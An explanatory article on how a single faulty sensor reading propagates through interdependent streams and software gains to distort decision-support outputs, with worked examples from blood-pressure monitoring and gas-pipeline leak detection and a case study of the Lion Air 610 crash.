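# How one faulty sensor reading can mislead an AI decision-support system, and how the error can be caught

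## What are interdependent sensor streams and cascading errors?

Decision-support AI is software that turns data into an assessment, forecast or recommendation to help a person make a decision. Much of the data comes from sensors. A sensor stream is the sequence of readings from one sensor over time. In sensor fusion, software combines several streams into one estimate of the state of the world. For instance, a hospital monitor may combine blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level.

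Sensor streams are interdependent when the quantities they measure affect each other, or when software needs one stream to correct or interpret another. This allows a slow, accurate sensor to correct a fast, inaccurate one, but it can also let an error spread. A cascading error starts in one stream and makes other estimates or conclusions wrong.

### From the sensor to the decision

Blood pressure monitoring on a hospital ward illustrates the whole path of a cascading error. The reference method is a catheter in an artery, which can very rarely cause serious complications such as major bleeding, according to *Continuous Blood Pressure Monitoring in Patients Having Surgery*. A finger sensor avoids the catheter. It shines infrared light through the finger to measure how much blood the arteries hold, and a controller tightens or loosens a small cuff many times a second to keep that amount constant.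 The cuff pressure needed to do this follows the pressure in the artery.

Some devices combine the finger sensor with a second one. *Changes of blood pressure following initiation of physical inactivity* describes the CNAP system, which also has an ordinary inflatable cuff on the upper arm. The software uses a proprietary formula to adjust the finger values to the arm cuff's reading, so the number on the screen comes from two sensors, although it looks like the output of one.

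Suppose the pressure gauge in the arm cuff reads 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) too high, and the correction to the finger data is a simple shift. At 100 readings a second, the sampling rate in *Autonomic aging*, a dataset on the circulation in healthy ageing, half an hour of finger data contains 180,000 values, all 15 mmHg too high. The fusion step combines them with heart rate and oxygen level. A model turns the result into a risk score, and the software recommends a doctor's visit if the pressure falls below, say, 65 mmHg. The patient's true pressure is 58, but the software receives a value of 73 and does not recommend a visit. A nurse who sees a steady trace and a low risk score on the screen goes on to the next bed.

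The ward and its alert rule are invented, but there is evidence that a correction step can pass on error from its source, though not as an exact copy. Wagner, Negulescu and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of the oscillometric calibration method on accuracy and precision*, compared CNAP finger readings with catheter readings in 43 intensive-care patients. Systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) differed by 11 mmHg on average and diastolic pressure (the trough) by 6. When they recalibrated the finger data by computer, using the catheter instead of the arm cuff, the average differences shrank to 5.5 and 3. The arm cuff was therefore responsible for much of the gap in these two pressures, but not all of it. For mean pressure, recalibration increased the average difference from 0.6 to 4 mmHg.

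### How streams differ, and how they fail

Heterogeneous streams differ in their units, which software can easily convert, and in their timing, which is harder to handle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that receives camera images about 30 times a second and motion readings up to 1,000 times a second, while its three-dimensional map of the surroundings updates about twice a second. The flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second, so it completes about a hundred cycles between map updates.

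A high rate does not guarantee fresh information either. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that a newly computed estimate may still depend on old sensor data, so its real age can be judged only by when the data were acquired. With the finger sensor, for example, a value on the screen may be a hundredth of a second old, while the arm reading that sets its level dates from the start of the session. The recording systems in *Autonomic aging* took that arm reading once at start-up, and where they repeated it later, the finger signal stopped briefly.

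Streams also fail in different ways. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a toolkit that adds simulated faults to recorded driving data. To simulate a crash in a sensor's driver software, the toolkit repeats the last good image for a camera, which still looks believable, but delivers an empty scan for a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances).

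The main types of fault are these:

| Fault | What happens to the readings | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | The arm cuff reads 15 mmHg too high all day |
| Drift | The offset grows slowly | The cuff reads 1 mmHg too high in January and 15 in June |
| Frozen value | The same number repeats | Heart rate stays at exactly 72 for twenty minutes |
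| Saturation | The sensor reaches the end of its range and stays there | A gauge with a maximum of 250 mmHg shows 250 for anything higher |
| Spike | A reading jumps briefly and returns | One reading of 210 appears between two of 120 |
| Dropout | Readings are missing | The oxygen clip slips off the finger |
| Wrong timestamp | The value is right but the time is not | A slow clock places a reading before a drug dose instead of after it |

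The boundaries between fault types are not sharp. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a bias can be what remains of an earlier drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into those of value, timing and availability, and groups frozen sensors with missing data because a repeated number carries no new information. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, defines a frozen value as an output that equals a constant s from time τ until τ + Δ, whatever the true signal does. A frozen sensor is more deceptive than missing data because that constant may lie well inside the normal range, such as a heart rate of 72.

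### Fault, error and failure

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry standard better known as ISO 26262, distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which mean much the same in ordinary speech. Possenti and colleagues restate its definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. On the ward, the bad gauge is the fault, the extra 15 mmHg is the error and the missing alert is the failure.

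Gammelli and colleagues write the error as e = m − v, where m is the measured value and v the true one. They distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that one could in principle model, from random errors, which do not. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not a systematic error such as a bias, so the mean of 180,000 finger values still contains any bias they share.

A fault can exist without an error. If a thermometer freezes at 37.0 °C while the patient's temperature happens to be 37.0 °C, the reading is correct, for now. Errors also occur without a fault. According to *Can Currently Available Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Monitors Replace Invasive Measurement*, automated arm cuffs read low pressures too high and high pressures too low in comparison with a catheter. That is how the method behaves, and an engineer who looks for broken cuffs will not find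 it. (Usage varies here. Possenti and colleagues extend "fault" to fog and glare, which spoil the readings of a sensor in perfect order.)

The three terms also apply differently at different levels of a system. ISO explains in its guidelines to the standard that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system. For the maker of the arm cuff, a wrong pressure reading is a failure of the product. For the maker of the monitor, it is a fault in one part, and for whoever built the risk score, it is a fault in an external input.

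### Physical and computational dependence

Two quantities depend on each other physically when a change in one affects the other. For example, the heart usually beats faster when blood pressure falls. Two sensor streams depend on each other computationally when software uses a reading from one to correct or interpret the other, as with the arm cuff and the finger sensor.

A faulty sensor can directly corrupt a healthy sensor's output only through computational dependence. For example, a broken arm cuff makes the finger values wrong even though the finger sensor works. A broken heart-rate sensor, however, changes neither the patient's blood pressure nor the pressure sensor's output.

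Gammelli and colleagues describe how an error cascades through the inertial measurement unit, the motion sensor in phones, drones and vehicles. Its accelerometer measures acceleration, including gravity, and its gyroscope measures rotation, from which software works out the device's tilt. The software uses the tilt to subtract gravity from the accelerometer reading, then sums the remaining acceleration over time to get speed, and sums speed over time to get position. If the gyroscope drifts until the tilt is wrong by one degree, the software subtracts gravity in a slightly wrong direction. About 0.17 m/s² of gravity (9.81 × sin 1°) then remains as sideways acceleration, even if the vehicle is standing still. The gyroscope's error has now corrupted a correct accelerometer reading, and it builds up in the speed and position.

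This kind of dependence is a design choice. *Noninvasive continuous hemodynamic monitoring* reports that the CNAP and a device called the Finometer need the extra arm cuff, while the Nexfin, another finger device, needs no external calibration. A faulty arm cuff therefore cannot affect the Nexfin's readings.

Physical dependence is harmless until a model learns it. A model trained on thousands of patients will learn the link between falling blood pressure and a faster heart rate, and will use heart rate to help forecast pressure. A fault in the heart-rate sensor will then affect the pressure forecast. Training has turned a physical dependence into a computational one that no engineer chose or drew in a diagram.

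An error can also spread indirectly, through the actions it causes. If a doctor gives a drug because of a false pressure reading, the patient's heart rate really changes, and a working heart-rate sensor correctly measures the change. Yang and colleagues describe the same loop in robots, where an action based on a wrong estimate changes both the surroundings and what the sensors can observe next.

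### Dependence that correlation misses

To find out which streams depend on each other, analysts often compute correlations first. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Many real dependences are nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one quantity on another varies with their current values. The correlation between two quantities can be zero even when they depend on each other in this way.

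If x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and y = x², then y takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. x determines y exactly, but their correlation is zero because the falling left half of the curve cancels the rising right half. The same is true for any x distributed symmetrically around zero. The numerator of the correlation is the covariance, E[xy] − E[x]E[y], where E is the average. Here it equals E[x³] − E[x]E[x²], which is zero because E[x³] and E[x] are both zero by symmetry.

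The result depends on the range of the data. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the correlation between x and x² is about 0.97. Electricity demand follows a somewhat similar pattern in places with cold winters and hot summers, rising in both cold and hot weather. Its correlation with temperature would be strongly positive in July and strongly negative in January, but could be near zero over a whole year. A designer who relied on the yearly figure would wrongly conclude that a faulty thermometer has little effect on a demand forecast.

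Nonlinearity also means that the effect of an error depends on the true value of the input. If x reads 0.1 too high, the computed y is off by 0.41 when the true x is 2, by 0.01 when it is 0, and by −0.39 when it is −2. The ratio of output change to input change is called the gain, and it largely determines whether an error grows or shrinks.

Checking each stream separately does not help much here. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) describes failures in which every series looks normal but the relation between them has gone wrong, and cites the spread of financial crises between markets as a well-documented case. A heart rate of 60 is unremarkable, and so is a moderate fall in blood pressure. Together, they may mean that a sensor is faulty or that the patient takes a drug that slows the heart.

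### Cascades, coincidences and common causes

Several sensor streams can be wrong at once because of independent faults, which are not a cascade. For example, the arm cuff's gauge may go bad on the same day that the oxygen clip slips off, for unrelated reasons. If each fault is rare, both happening together is even rarer.

ISO defines two types of failure for linked faults. In a cascading failure, one element fails from a root cause and then causes another to fail. For example, a faulty gauge corrupts the finger values, which then corrupt the risk score. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. For example, a power dip resets the arm cuff and the oxygen sensor together. Such an event can make backup sensors fail too. ISO notes that a cascading failure may itself be the root cause of a common cause failure. Yang and colleagues give a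 fitting example, in which a robot's planner and its safety monitor both use the same wrong estimate of the robot's state and so both accept an unsafe action.

Many tests of forecasting models don't cover cascading errors. They add random noise independently to each reading, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TS-Fault* that no amount of such noise can imitate a fault that travels from one stream to the next. Windmann and colleagues simulate realistic faults, but only one at a time. They leave out cascades so that they can attribute any change in the forecast to the fault they injected. This is sound experimental practice, but it means that a good score on their benchmark is no evidence of how well a model handles cascades.

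To the person relying on the outputs, a cascading error looks like agreement. The nurse has an arm reading, a finger trace, a risk score and a silent alarm, and all four suggest that the patient is stable. But all four depend on the same gauge, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

To tell a cascade from independent or common-cause faults, we can imagine repairing one sensor and ask what else would recover. If the arm cuff's gauge and the oxygen sensor failed independently, or a common cause damaged both, replacing the gauge would not fix the oxygen sensor. In a cascade, all the readings that depend on the gauge can recover too, though not necessarily at once. The finger values would stay 15 mmHg too high until the next calibration.

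## When does one wrong reading grow, and when does it fade?

An error in a sensor reading usually passes through several calculations, each with its own gain, before it reaches the advice on the screen. The error grows where the gain is larger than 1 in magnitude, shrinks where it is smaller, and changes sign where the gain is negative. In a leak alarm on a gas pipeline, for example, the error from one wrong reading can shrink in one calculation and grow in the next.

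### A gas meter and a leak alarm

Gas companies often measure flow with an orifice meter, a plate with a hole in it that partly blocks the pipe. The gas speeds up through the hole, and its pressure drops. *Pressure-based Flowmeters*, a textbook chapter, uses the conservation of energy to derive the mass of gas that passes per second, W = k√(ρΔP), where ΔP is the pressure drop across the plate, ρ is the density of the gas and k is a constant for the meter.

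Software can calculate the gas's density from the pressure P in the pipe and the temperature T, because a gas is denser at higher pressure and less dense at higher temperature. The flow is proportional to √(ΔP·P/T), where ΔP is the pressure difference, P is measured from vacuum and T from absolute zero, so every flow value combines readings from three sensors.

A leak detector compares the readings of two such meters. *Pipeline leak detection* (Yadav, 2019) explains that the difference between what enters a section of pipe and what leaves it must equal what accumulates inside, so any discrepancy points to a leak. Suppose nothing accumulates, the true inflow is 100 units an hour and the true outflow is 99, so one unit leaks out every hour. The software sounds an alarm at a difference of 5, and a controller then decides whether to shut the pipeline.

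Now the pressure gauge at the inlet starts to read 20% too high. The computed inflow rises to 100 × √1.2, or about 109.5, so the square root reduces the 20% error to 9.5%. The software then subtracts the outflow and gets a leak of 10.5 instead of 1, which sets off the alarm.

The subtraction leaves the error at 9.5 units but raises it from 9.5% of the inflow (100) to 950% of the leak (1). In percentage terms, the gain is the inflow divided by the leak, here 100, so a smaller leak gives a higher gain. The same thing happens wherever software subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers.

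Even meters that work properly have this problem. The American Gas Association's *Orifice Metering of Natural Gas and Other Related Hydrocarbon Fluids* (1990), an industry standard, calculates an uncertainty of ±0.67% for an example gas meter. If two such meters err independently, the uncertainty of their difference is about ±0.94 units. That is almost as large as the leak, so an alarm set at 1 unit could not reliably distinguish a leak from meter error.

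Suppose instead that the section of pipe is short and both meters use the same faulty gauge. The computed inflow is still 109.5, but the outflow rises too, to 108.4, so the computed leak is only about 1.1. The shared error almost cancels out in the leak estimate, but both flows are still too high, and a customer who pays by the meter would pay for 9.5% too much gas. Sharing a gauge would also do harm if two pipes supplied a town and the software added their flows, because the errors would add up.

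### The table of gains

With more sensors, it helps to put the gains in a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry in the table below is the change in that row's output, in flow units, when that column's reading rises by 1%.

| | Inlet pressure | Inlet temperature | Outlet pressure | One pressure gauge for both meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | +0.500 |
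| Outflow | 0 | 0 | +0.495 | +0.495 |
| Leak | +0.500 | −0.500 | −0.495 | +0.005 |

For small errors, the output error is approximately the sum of each reading's error times its gain, or Δy ≈ JΔx, where J is the Jacobian. If inlet pressure and inlet temperature both read 2% too high, their effects on the computed inflow cancel (+1 − 1 = 0), so neither fault shows up there. A 2% temperature error is only about 6 °C, because the percentage is measured from absolute zero. A thermometer that reads 300 K (27 °C) when the gas is at 290 K lowers the computed inflow to 98.3, which is enough to hide the real leak.

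The ±0.5 entries come from the square root, and the American Gas Association lists the same values for pressure and temperature. The gain for the hole's diameter is much higher, about 2.1 in the association's example, because flow depends on the hole's area. Sand can erode the hole, according to Penn State's course page *Gas Metering*. If the hole grows 1% wider and nobody updates the software, the computed flow will be about 2.1% too low, even if every sensor works.

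The gain has to include every route from the reading to the output. Real gases differ slightly from the ideal gas law, and software corrects for this with a compressibility factor, which it may calculate from the same pressure reading. A pressure error then enters the density formula twice, directly and through the factor. For natural gas at moderate pipeline pressures, the factor falls as pressure rises. Because the formula divides by the factor, the true gain for pressure is slightly above 0.5.

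The sign of the gain, meaning whether a reading that is too high raises or lowers the result, depends on which quantity the software reports. Penn State gives the formula for the volume of gas at the pressure in the pipe, rather than its mass, and pressure is in the denominator of that formula. The same faulty gauge would therefore lower the computed inflow to 91.3 and produce a leak of −7.7, as if gas were seeping into the pipe. An alarm that responds only to positive differences would not go off.

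When one calculation follows another, their percentage gains multiply. For the inlet pressure, the gain is 0.5 in the meter and 100 in the subtraction, so the total gain from the gauge to the leak is 50. Later steps can therefore make a good sensor's small errors harmful or damp a poor sensor's large ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, describes the same effect in longer chains. A false object at medium distance may not matter in itself, but the module that predicts movement can extend the object's path until a collision seems imminent, and the vehicle then brakes hard.

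### Large errors and second-order terms

The Jacobian treats each curve as a straight line. To account for the bend, we can add a second-order term:

Δy ≈ f′(x)Δx + ½f″(x)Δx²

Here f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If e is the fractional error in the pressure reading, the computed inflow is approximately 100 × (1 + e/2 − e²/8).

| Pressure reading | Straight line | With second-order term | Exact inflow |
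|---|---|---|---|
| 2% too high | 101.0 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 20% too high | 110.0 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Twice the true value | 150.0 | 137.5 | 141.4 |
| Zero | 50.0 | 37.5 | 0 |

The second-order term is e/4 times the size of the first-order term, so at a 20% error it is only 5% as large. That is half a unit, which hardly matters for the inflow but is half the size of the true leak. If a gauge fails and reads zero, neither approximation is useful.

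Second-order terms matter most where the slope is zero, because the Jacobian then predicts no error. They also matter when several readings are wrong, because the errors can interact. Suppose the pressure and the pressure drop at the inlet both read 20% too high. Starting from 100, the straight-line terms add 20, the two squared terms together subtract 1, and a term for the product of the two errors adds 1 back, giving exactly 120. Testing one fault at a time would not reveal the product term.

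The curvature of the square root can create a lasting error even when every reading is correct. Compressors make the flow pulsate. Suppose the pressure drop at the inlet is 20% above its average half the time and 20% below it the other half. The flow then alternates between 109.5 and 89.4, with an average of 99.5. If the software averages the pressure drop before taking the square root, it gets 100, which makes the leak look half a unit bigger.

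The standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) notes that when a function is nonlinear, it may be better to average the results than the inputs. This is right for the pulsating flow, but if the flow is steady and only the gauge is noisy, it is better to average the readings first, because the average of their square roots would be too low.

In both cases the shift is about ½f″u², where u is the standard deviation of the input. The standard guide already had second-order terms for the uncertainty of a result, and *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer, 2005) provides formulas and a program for calculating them. A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the shift to the result itself when the nonlinearity is significant.

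### The same error in different conditions

When the relationship is a curve, the gain changes with the reading. Many gauges have an error of roughly fixed size, such as 0.25% of their full range. Suppose the gauge for the pressure drop measures up to 100 inches of water, a pressure unit common in the gas industry, and reads 0.25 inches too high. At full flow the drop is 100 inches, and the computed flow is about 0.12% too high. At half flow the drop is only 25 inches, and the computed flow is 0.5% too high. At a tenth of full flow the drop is 1 inch, so the reading is 25% too high and the computed flow is 12% too high. The American Gas Association plots how the error rises at low readings and suggests fitting one meter with several gauges for different ranges.

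Risk scores have the opposite shape, with low gain at both ends and high gain in the middle. Many use the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where p is the probability of an event. The model adds up its evidence as z, the log-odds, or ln(p/(1 − p)). If a faulty blood pressure reading adds one unit to z, a risk of 1% becomes 2.7%, a risk of 50% becomes 73%, and a risk of 99% becomes 99.6%.

The gain of this function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. The same small error therefore moves the score about 25 times as far for a borderline patient as for a low-risk one. A test on mostly healthy patients would make the model look robust, even though errors would change the score most for the patients whose treatment depends on it.

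Even a small change can be harmful. A rise from 1% to 2.7% is less than two percentage points, but it nearly triples the risk and would trigger an alert set at 2%. The Jacobian's straight-line estimate also has a larger relative error at 1% than at 50%. At 1% it predicts a rise of 1 point when the actual rise is 1.7, while at 50% it predicts 25 points when the actual rise is 23.

### Errors that return

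So far, each reading has passed through the software once, but many systems use part of one result as an input to the next calculation. For example, a pipeline operator's software may keep a running total of the gas in the pipe by adding the inflow and subtracting the outflow every hour. The faulty inlet gauge makes it add 9.5 nonexistent units an hour, or about 229 a day.

To prevent this, the software can pull the total back towards an independent estimate, for example from other pressure gauges along the pipe. Suppose it removes 10% of the error every hour. The remaining 90% carries over, so the loop gain g, the share of an error that returns after one pass, is 0.9. If each pass adds a new error d, the total error follows the rule

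new error = g × old error + d

and stops growing when it reaches d/(1 − g). At g = 0.9 that is ten times the hourly error, or about 95 units. If the software removes half of the error every hour, g is 0.5, and the total settles at twice the hourly error, or 19 units. The formula is the sum of all the passes, d(1 + g + g² + …).

A high loop gain also makes the error slower to reach its full size. At g = 0.9 it takes 22 hours to reach nine-tenths of its final size, but at g = 0.5 it takes only about four. A one-hour test at g = 0.9 would detect 9.5 units of error and miss the 85 that develop later.

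If the gauge is wrong for only one hour, the 9.5-unit error shrinks with each pass, and at g = 0.9 half of it is gone after about seven hours. Without any correction, g is 1 and the error stays in the total permanently.

The formula holds only if g lies between −1 and 1. At g = 1.5, an error of 1 grows to 2.5, then 4.75, then 8.1, and never settles, but the formula gives −2, a modest error in the opposite direction. When g is close to 1, misjudging it slightly can throw off the estimate of the final error by a lot, since a change in g from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles that error.

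Memory alone does not amplify an error. Software often smooths noisy readings by adding 10% of the new reading to 90% of the previous estimate. The loop gain is again 0.9, but only a tenth of each reading's error enters the estimate, so a lasting sensor bias of 5 gradually becomes a bias of 5 in the estimate.

A loop with a negative gain reduces errors, as in the flow calculation for an orifice meter. The formula includes a correction, the discharge coefficient, that depends slightly on the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent the flow is. The Reynolds number depends in turn on the flow, so the software has to calculate the coefficient and the flow together. When the computed flow is too high, the coefficient comes out slightly too low, which lowers the computed flow. In the American Gas Association's values for a 4-inch meter with a hole half as wide as the pipe, the loop gain is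 about −0.02 at Reynolds numbers of 4,000 to 10,000, so the loop removes about 2% of the error. At 500,000 and above, the gain is about −0.001 and the loop makes practically no difference.

Correcting loops can remove real signals along with errors. Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems* (2005) describes a leak detector that looks for changes in the leak signal rather than its absolute size, so that slow instrument drift does not trigger alarms. But existing leaks tended to become "embedded" in the software's picture of the pipeline. If the detector had not found a leak after 24 hours, it became less and less likely to find it.

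### Loops with many streams

With many streams, the loop gain becomes a matrix G, a table of the share of each estimate's error that passes into every other estimate. The lasting errors x satisfy x = d + Gx, where d lists the errors that enter directly. The solution is x = (I − G)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

In a hypothetical example with two neighbouring sections of pipe, A and B, half of the error in each section's estimate passes into the other at each step. The faulty gauge adds 9.5 units of error to A's estimate at each step and none to B's. The errors settle at 12.7 units in A and 6.4 in B, although all of B's sensors work.

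Repeated passes reach this solution only if the spectral radius of G, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which errors grow or shrink per pass in the long run. For A and B it is 0.5. If we add a third section and each section passes half of its error to each of the other two, the spectral radius rises to exactly 1 and the errors grow without limit. If each section passes 40% instead, the errors settle at 20.5 units in A and 13.6 in each of the others. An engineer who checked each link separately would find nothing alarming in any of the three designs, including the one whose errors grow without limit.

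An error can grow temporarily even when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose A and B each keep half of their own error from one step to the next, and A also receives ten times B's error. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a single error of 1 in B produces errors in A of 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 over the next four steps before fading. The peak could still set off an alarm.

In real systems, the entries of G are rarely constant. Zhao and colleagues include the gain between streams as a setting in their fault scenarios for forecasting models, so a tester can make the same kind of fault mild or severe.

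### Thresholds, limits and delays

An alarm is either on or off, so small errors usually have no effect on it. With a true leak of 1, the inlet gauge can read up to about 8% too high before the computed leak reaches the alarm threshold of 5. A slightly larger error changes the advice completely. If the true leak is 4, an error of 2% is enough. The damage therefore depends less on the size of the error than on how close the true value is to the threshold.

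An error in the other direction can hide a real leak. If 10 units are leaking and the gauge reads 20% too low, the software computes an inflow of 89.4, compares it with the true outflow of 90, and reports a leak of −0.6. Raising the threshold would prevent more false alarms, but Yadav points out that it would also make the system miss more real leaks.

An alarm set at 5% of the flow is crude by industry standards. The system in the Oil & Gas Journal article had a 95% chance of finding a leak of about 0.65% of the pipeline's design flow within 24 hours, with less than one false alarm a month per section. In an orifice meter, a pressure gauge that suddenly read 1.3% too high would produce an error about the size of that leak. The system also waited until a leak had persisted and enough volume had gone missing before raising an alarm, which filters out brief spikes but not lasting faults.

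Limits can stop an error from growing. If the software caps pressure readings at 5% above normal, the faulty gauge can raise the computed inflow only to 102.5. The computed leak is then 3.5, and no alarm sounds. However, if the pressure really rose by more than 5%, the computed flow would be too low.

A limit in the wrong place can instead make the error keep growing. In the running total with g = 0.9, the correction eventually has to remove 9.5 units an hour to offset the faulty gauge. If the software may correct by at most 5 units an hour, the error keeps growing by 4.5 units every hour instead of settling at 95. The loop gain for small errors is still 0.9, so the system would appear stable in a linear analysis.

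Delay can turn a correction into a source of error. Suppose that every hour, the software subtracts half of the measured error from the total. With fresh data, a single error of 10 units shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With data three hours old, the software keeps subtracting after the error has gone, so the error swings to −12.5, then to +15, and the swings keep growing. With data two hours old, the swings gradually die out.

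Two correct readings can also produce an error if they come from different times. If the inflow rises from 100 to 110 and the outflow from 99 to 109, the leak is still 1. But if the new outflow figure arrives an hour late, the software subtracts 99 from 110 and reports a leak of 11.

### Measuring the gains of a model

These calculations used formulas short enough to differentiate by hand. A trained model also has gains, though it may have millions of parameters. JCGM allows for functions that exist only as an algorithm, and their gains can be estimated by changing an input slightly, running the algorithm again and comparing the outputs. The estimate can depend on the size of the change. Raising the inlet pressure by 1% leaves the leak alarm off, which suggests a gain of zero, but raising it by 20% sets the alarm off. A test for faults therefore has to use changes as large as the faults and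 be run in conditions where the advice is close to changing.

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes two main methods for estimating how input errors affect a result. One uses the straight-line approximation. The other, the Monte Carlo method, draws thousands of plausible sets of inputs at random and runs the full calculation on each to find the spread of the results. The Monte Carlo method can handle curves and thresholds, but it only covers errors included in the simulation. If the simulation is set up for a gauge that is accurate to within 0.5%, it will almost never include a reading that is 20% too high.

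JCGM also warns against leaving out dependencies between inputs without good reason. Suppose both meters in the leak detector use the same pressure gauge, whose error has a standard deviation of 2%. If the simulation correctly draws one error per run and applies it to both meters, the computed leak varies by about 0.01 units. Drawing a separate error for each meter increases that variation to about 1.4 units, 140 times as much.

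## What happened in real failures that began with a bad reading?

In several failures, official investigators traced the problem to one wrong value that spread through working equipment. Three especially well-documented cases are the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, the sudden dives of Qantas flight 72 in 2008 and the North American blackout of August 2003.

All three failures involved conventional software, built from formulas, thresholds and timers that engineers wrote, rather than a model trained on data. The software in the two aircraft went beyond decision support because it also moved the control surfaces, but the same faulty data produced the speeds, altitudes and warnings that the pilots had to act on. The blackout is closer to decision support because the tools that failed mainly informed people in control rooms.

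### Lion Air 610

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, which turn with the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left vane reading about 21° too high. The plane crashed into the sea 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

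The vane was a replacement. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) describes how the captain's speed and altitude had repeatedly disappeared from the display in the preceding days, leaving only warning flags. A coil in the old left sensor lost its connection below about 60 °C, and the computers detected the missing signal and stopped displaying the numbers. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar fitted a used sensor that a Florida workshop had repaired the year before. Its signal was clean but had a constant bias, which is much harder to detect than a missing signal, and the computers accepted it.

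A test after installation should have revealed the bias. The recommended method needs a special fixture, which was not available in Denpasar. The alternative is to move the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and to check the value on the stall-warning computer at each position. The engineer did not record the values, and the photographs of the computer that investigators later received were of a different aircraft. The built-in electronic test found no current faults.

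Inside the sensor, two devices called resolvers convert the vane's angle into electrical signals. One resolver feeds the stall-warning computer, and the other feeds the left air data unit, which calculates speed and altitude. This looks like two independent measurements, but both resolvers sit on the same vane. In a passage that Bellamy (2019) quotes, KNKT attributes the false inputs to "misaligned resolvers", in the plural, so the second circuit offered no protection. From there the error spread to at least five functions:

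| Function | How it uses the angle of attack | What the pilots noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed and altitude | The air data unit combines it with air pressure and temperature | The captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173; half a minute later they showed 340 and 570 feet |
| Stall warning | A computer checks whether the angle is close to a stall | The captain's control column shook for most of the flight |
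| Minimum speed | The stall-warning computer calculates the limit shown on the display | The captain's minimum rose to about 285 knots and later met the maximum |
| Control feel | The aircraft changes the force needed to move the column at high angles | A warning light for the "feel" system came on |
| MCAS | The software lowers the nose if the angle exceeds a threshold | The nose repeatedly dropped |

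The 21° error affected some outputs much more than others. The captain's airspeed display read only about 5% lower than the first officer's, but the stall warning and MCAS activate when a reading crosses a threshold, so they responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. At one point, an automatic voice called out that the airspeed was low while air traffic control's radar showed the aircraft moving at 322 knots over the ground.

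MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the 737 MAX handle better when pilots fly manually at high angles of attack with the flaps up. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers runs MCAS on each flight, using only the vane on its own side. The left computer runs it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate. If the right computer had been running MCAS, the bad left vane would not have triggered it, although the shaking and the false speeds would have remained.

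Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and MCAS then returns the stabiliser to where it was. With a 21° bias, the reading stayed high even as the nose dropped. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS reset after five seconds and started again, because its designers had assumed that pilots would fully undo each stabiliser movement.

MCAS began activating repeatedly about five minutes into the flight, when the flaps came fully up. Over the next five minutes the crew, mostly the captain, countered it about 20 times and kept the stabiliser setting between roughly 4.5 and 6.3 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain then handed over to the first officer, whose shorter corrections each removed less than MCAS had added, so the setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 in less than a minute. By then the first officer was pulling on the column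 with 93 pounds of force. On earlier 737s, pulling back would have stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had designed that cut-off not to work while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to be able to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot pulls back.

Comparing the two vanes could have pointed to the source. Boeing had specified an alert, AOA DISAGREE, for when the vanes differ by 10° or more for ten seconds. It was meant to be standard on every 737 MAX, but in the delivered software it worked only with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety and planned a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not chosen the dial, so its pilots saw messages that the speeds and altitudes disagreed, but none about the disagreement between the vanes that caused this.

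The missing alert might not have saved the flight by itself, since its checklist called for no action by the crew, but it could have mattered more to the mechanics. On the evening before the crash, another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane. They stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. They reported the speed and altitude messages and the "feel" light, but did not mention cutting the power or the shaking control column. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the left pressure system, cleaned a connector and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. The manual lists the angle-of-attack sensor fifth among six possible causes of a speed disagreement. According to KNKT, only the procedure for the missing alert would have fixed the problem.

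The next morning's crew also worked on the symptoms. The first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it out between radio calls, while the captain countered MCAS. Neither pilot identified the moving stabiliser as the main problem, and KNKT found that the manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS. Shortly before the crash, the captain told air traffic control that the aircraft's altitude was unknown because every instrument showed a different altitude.

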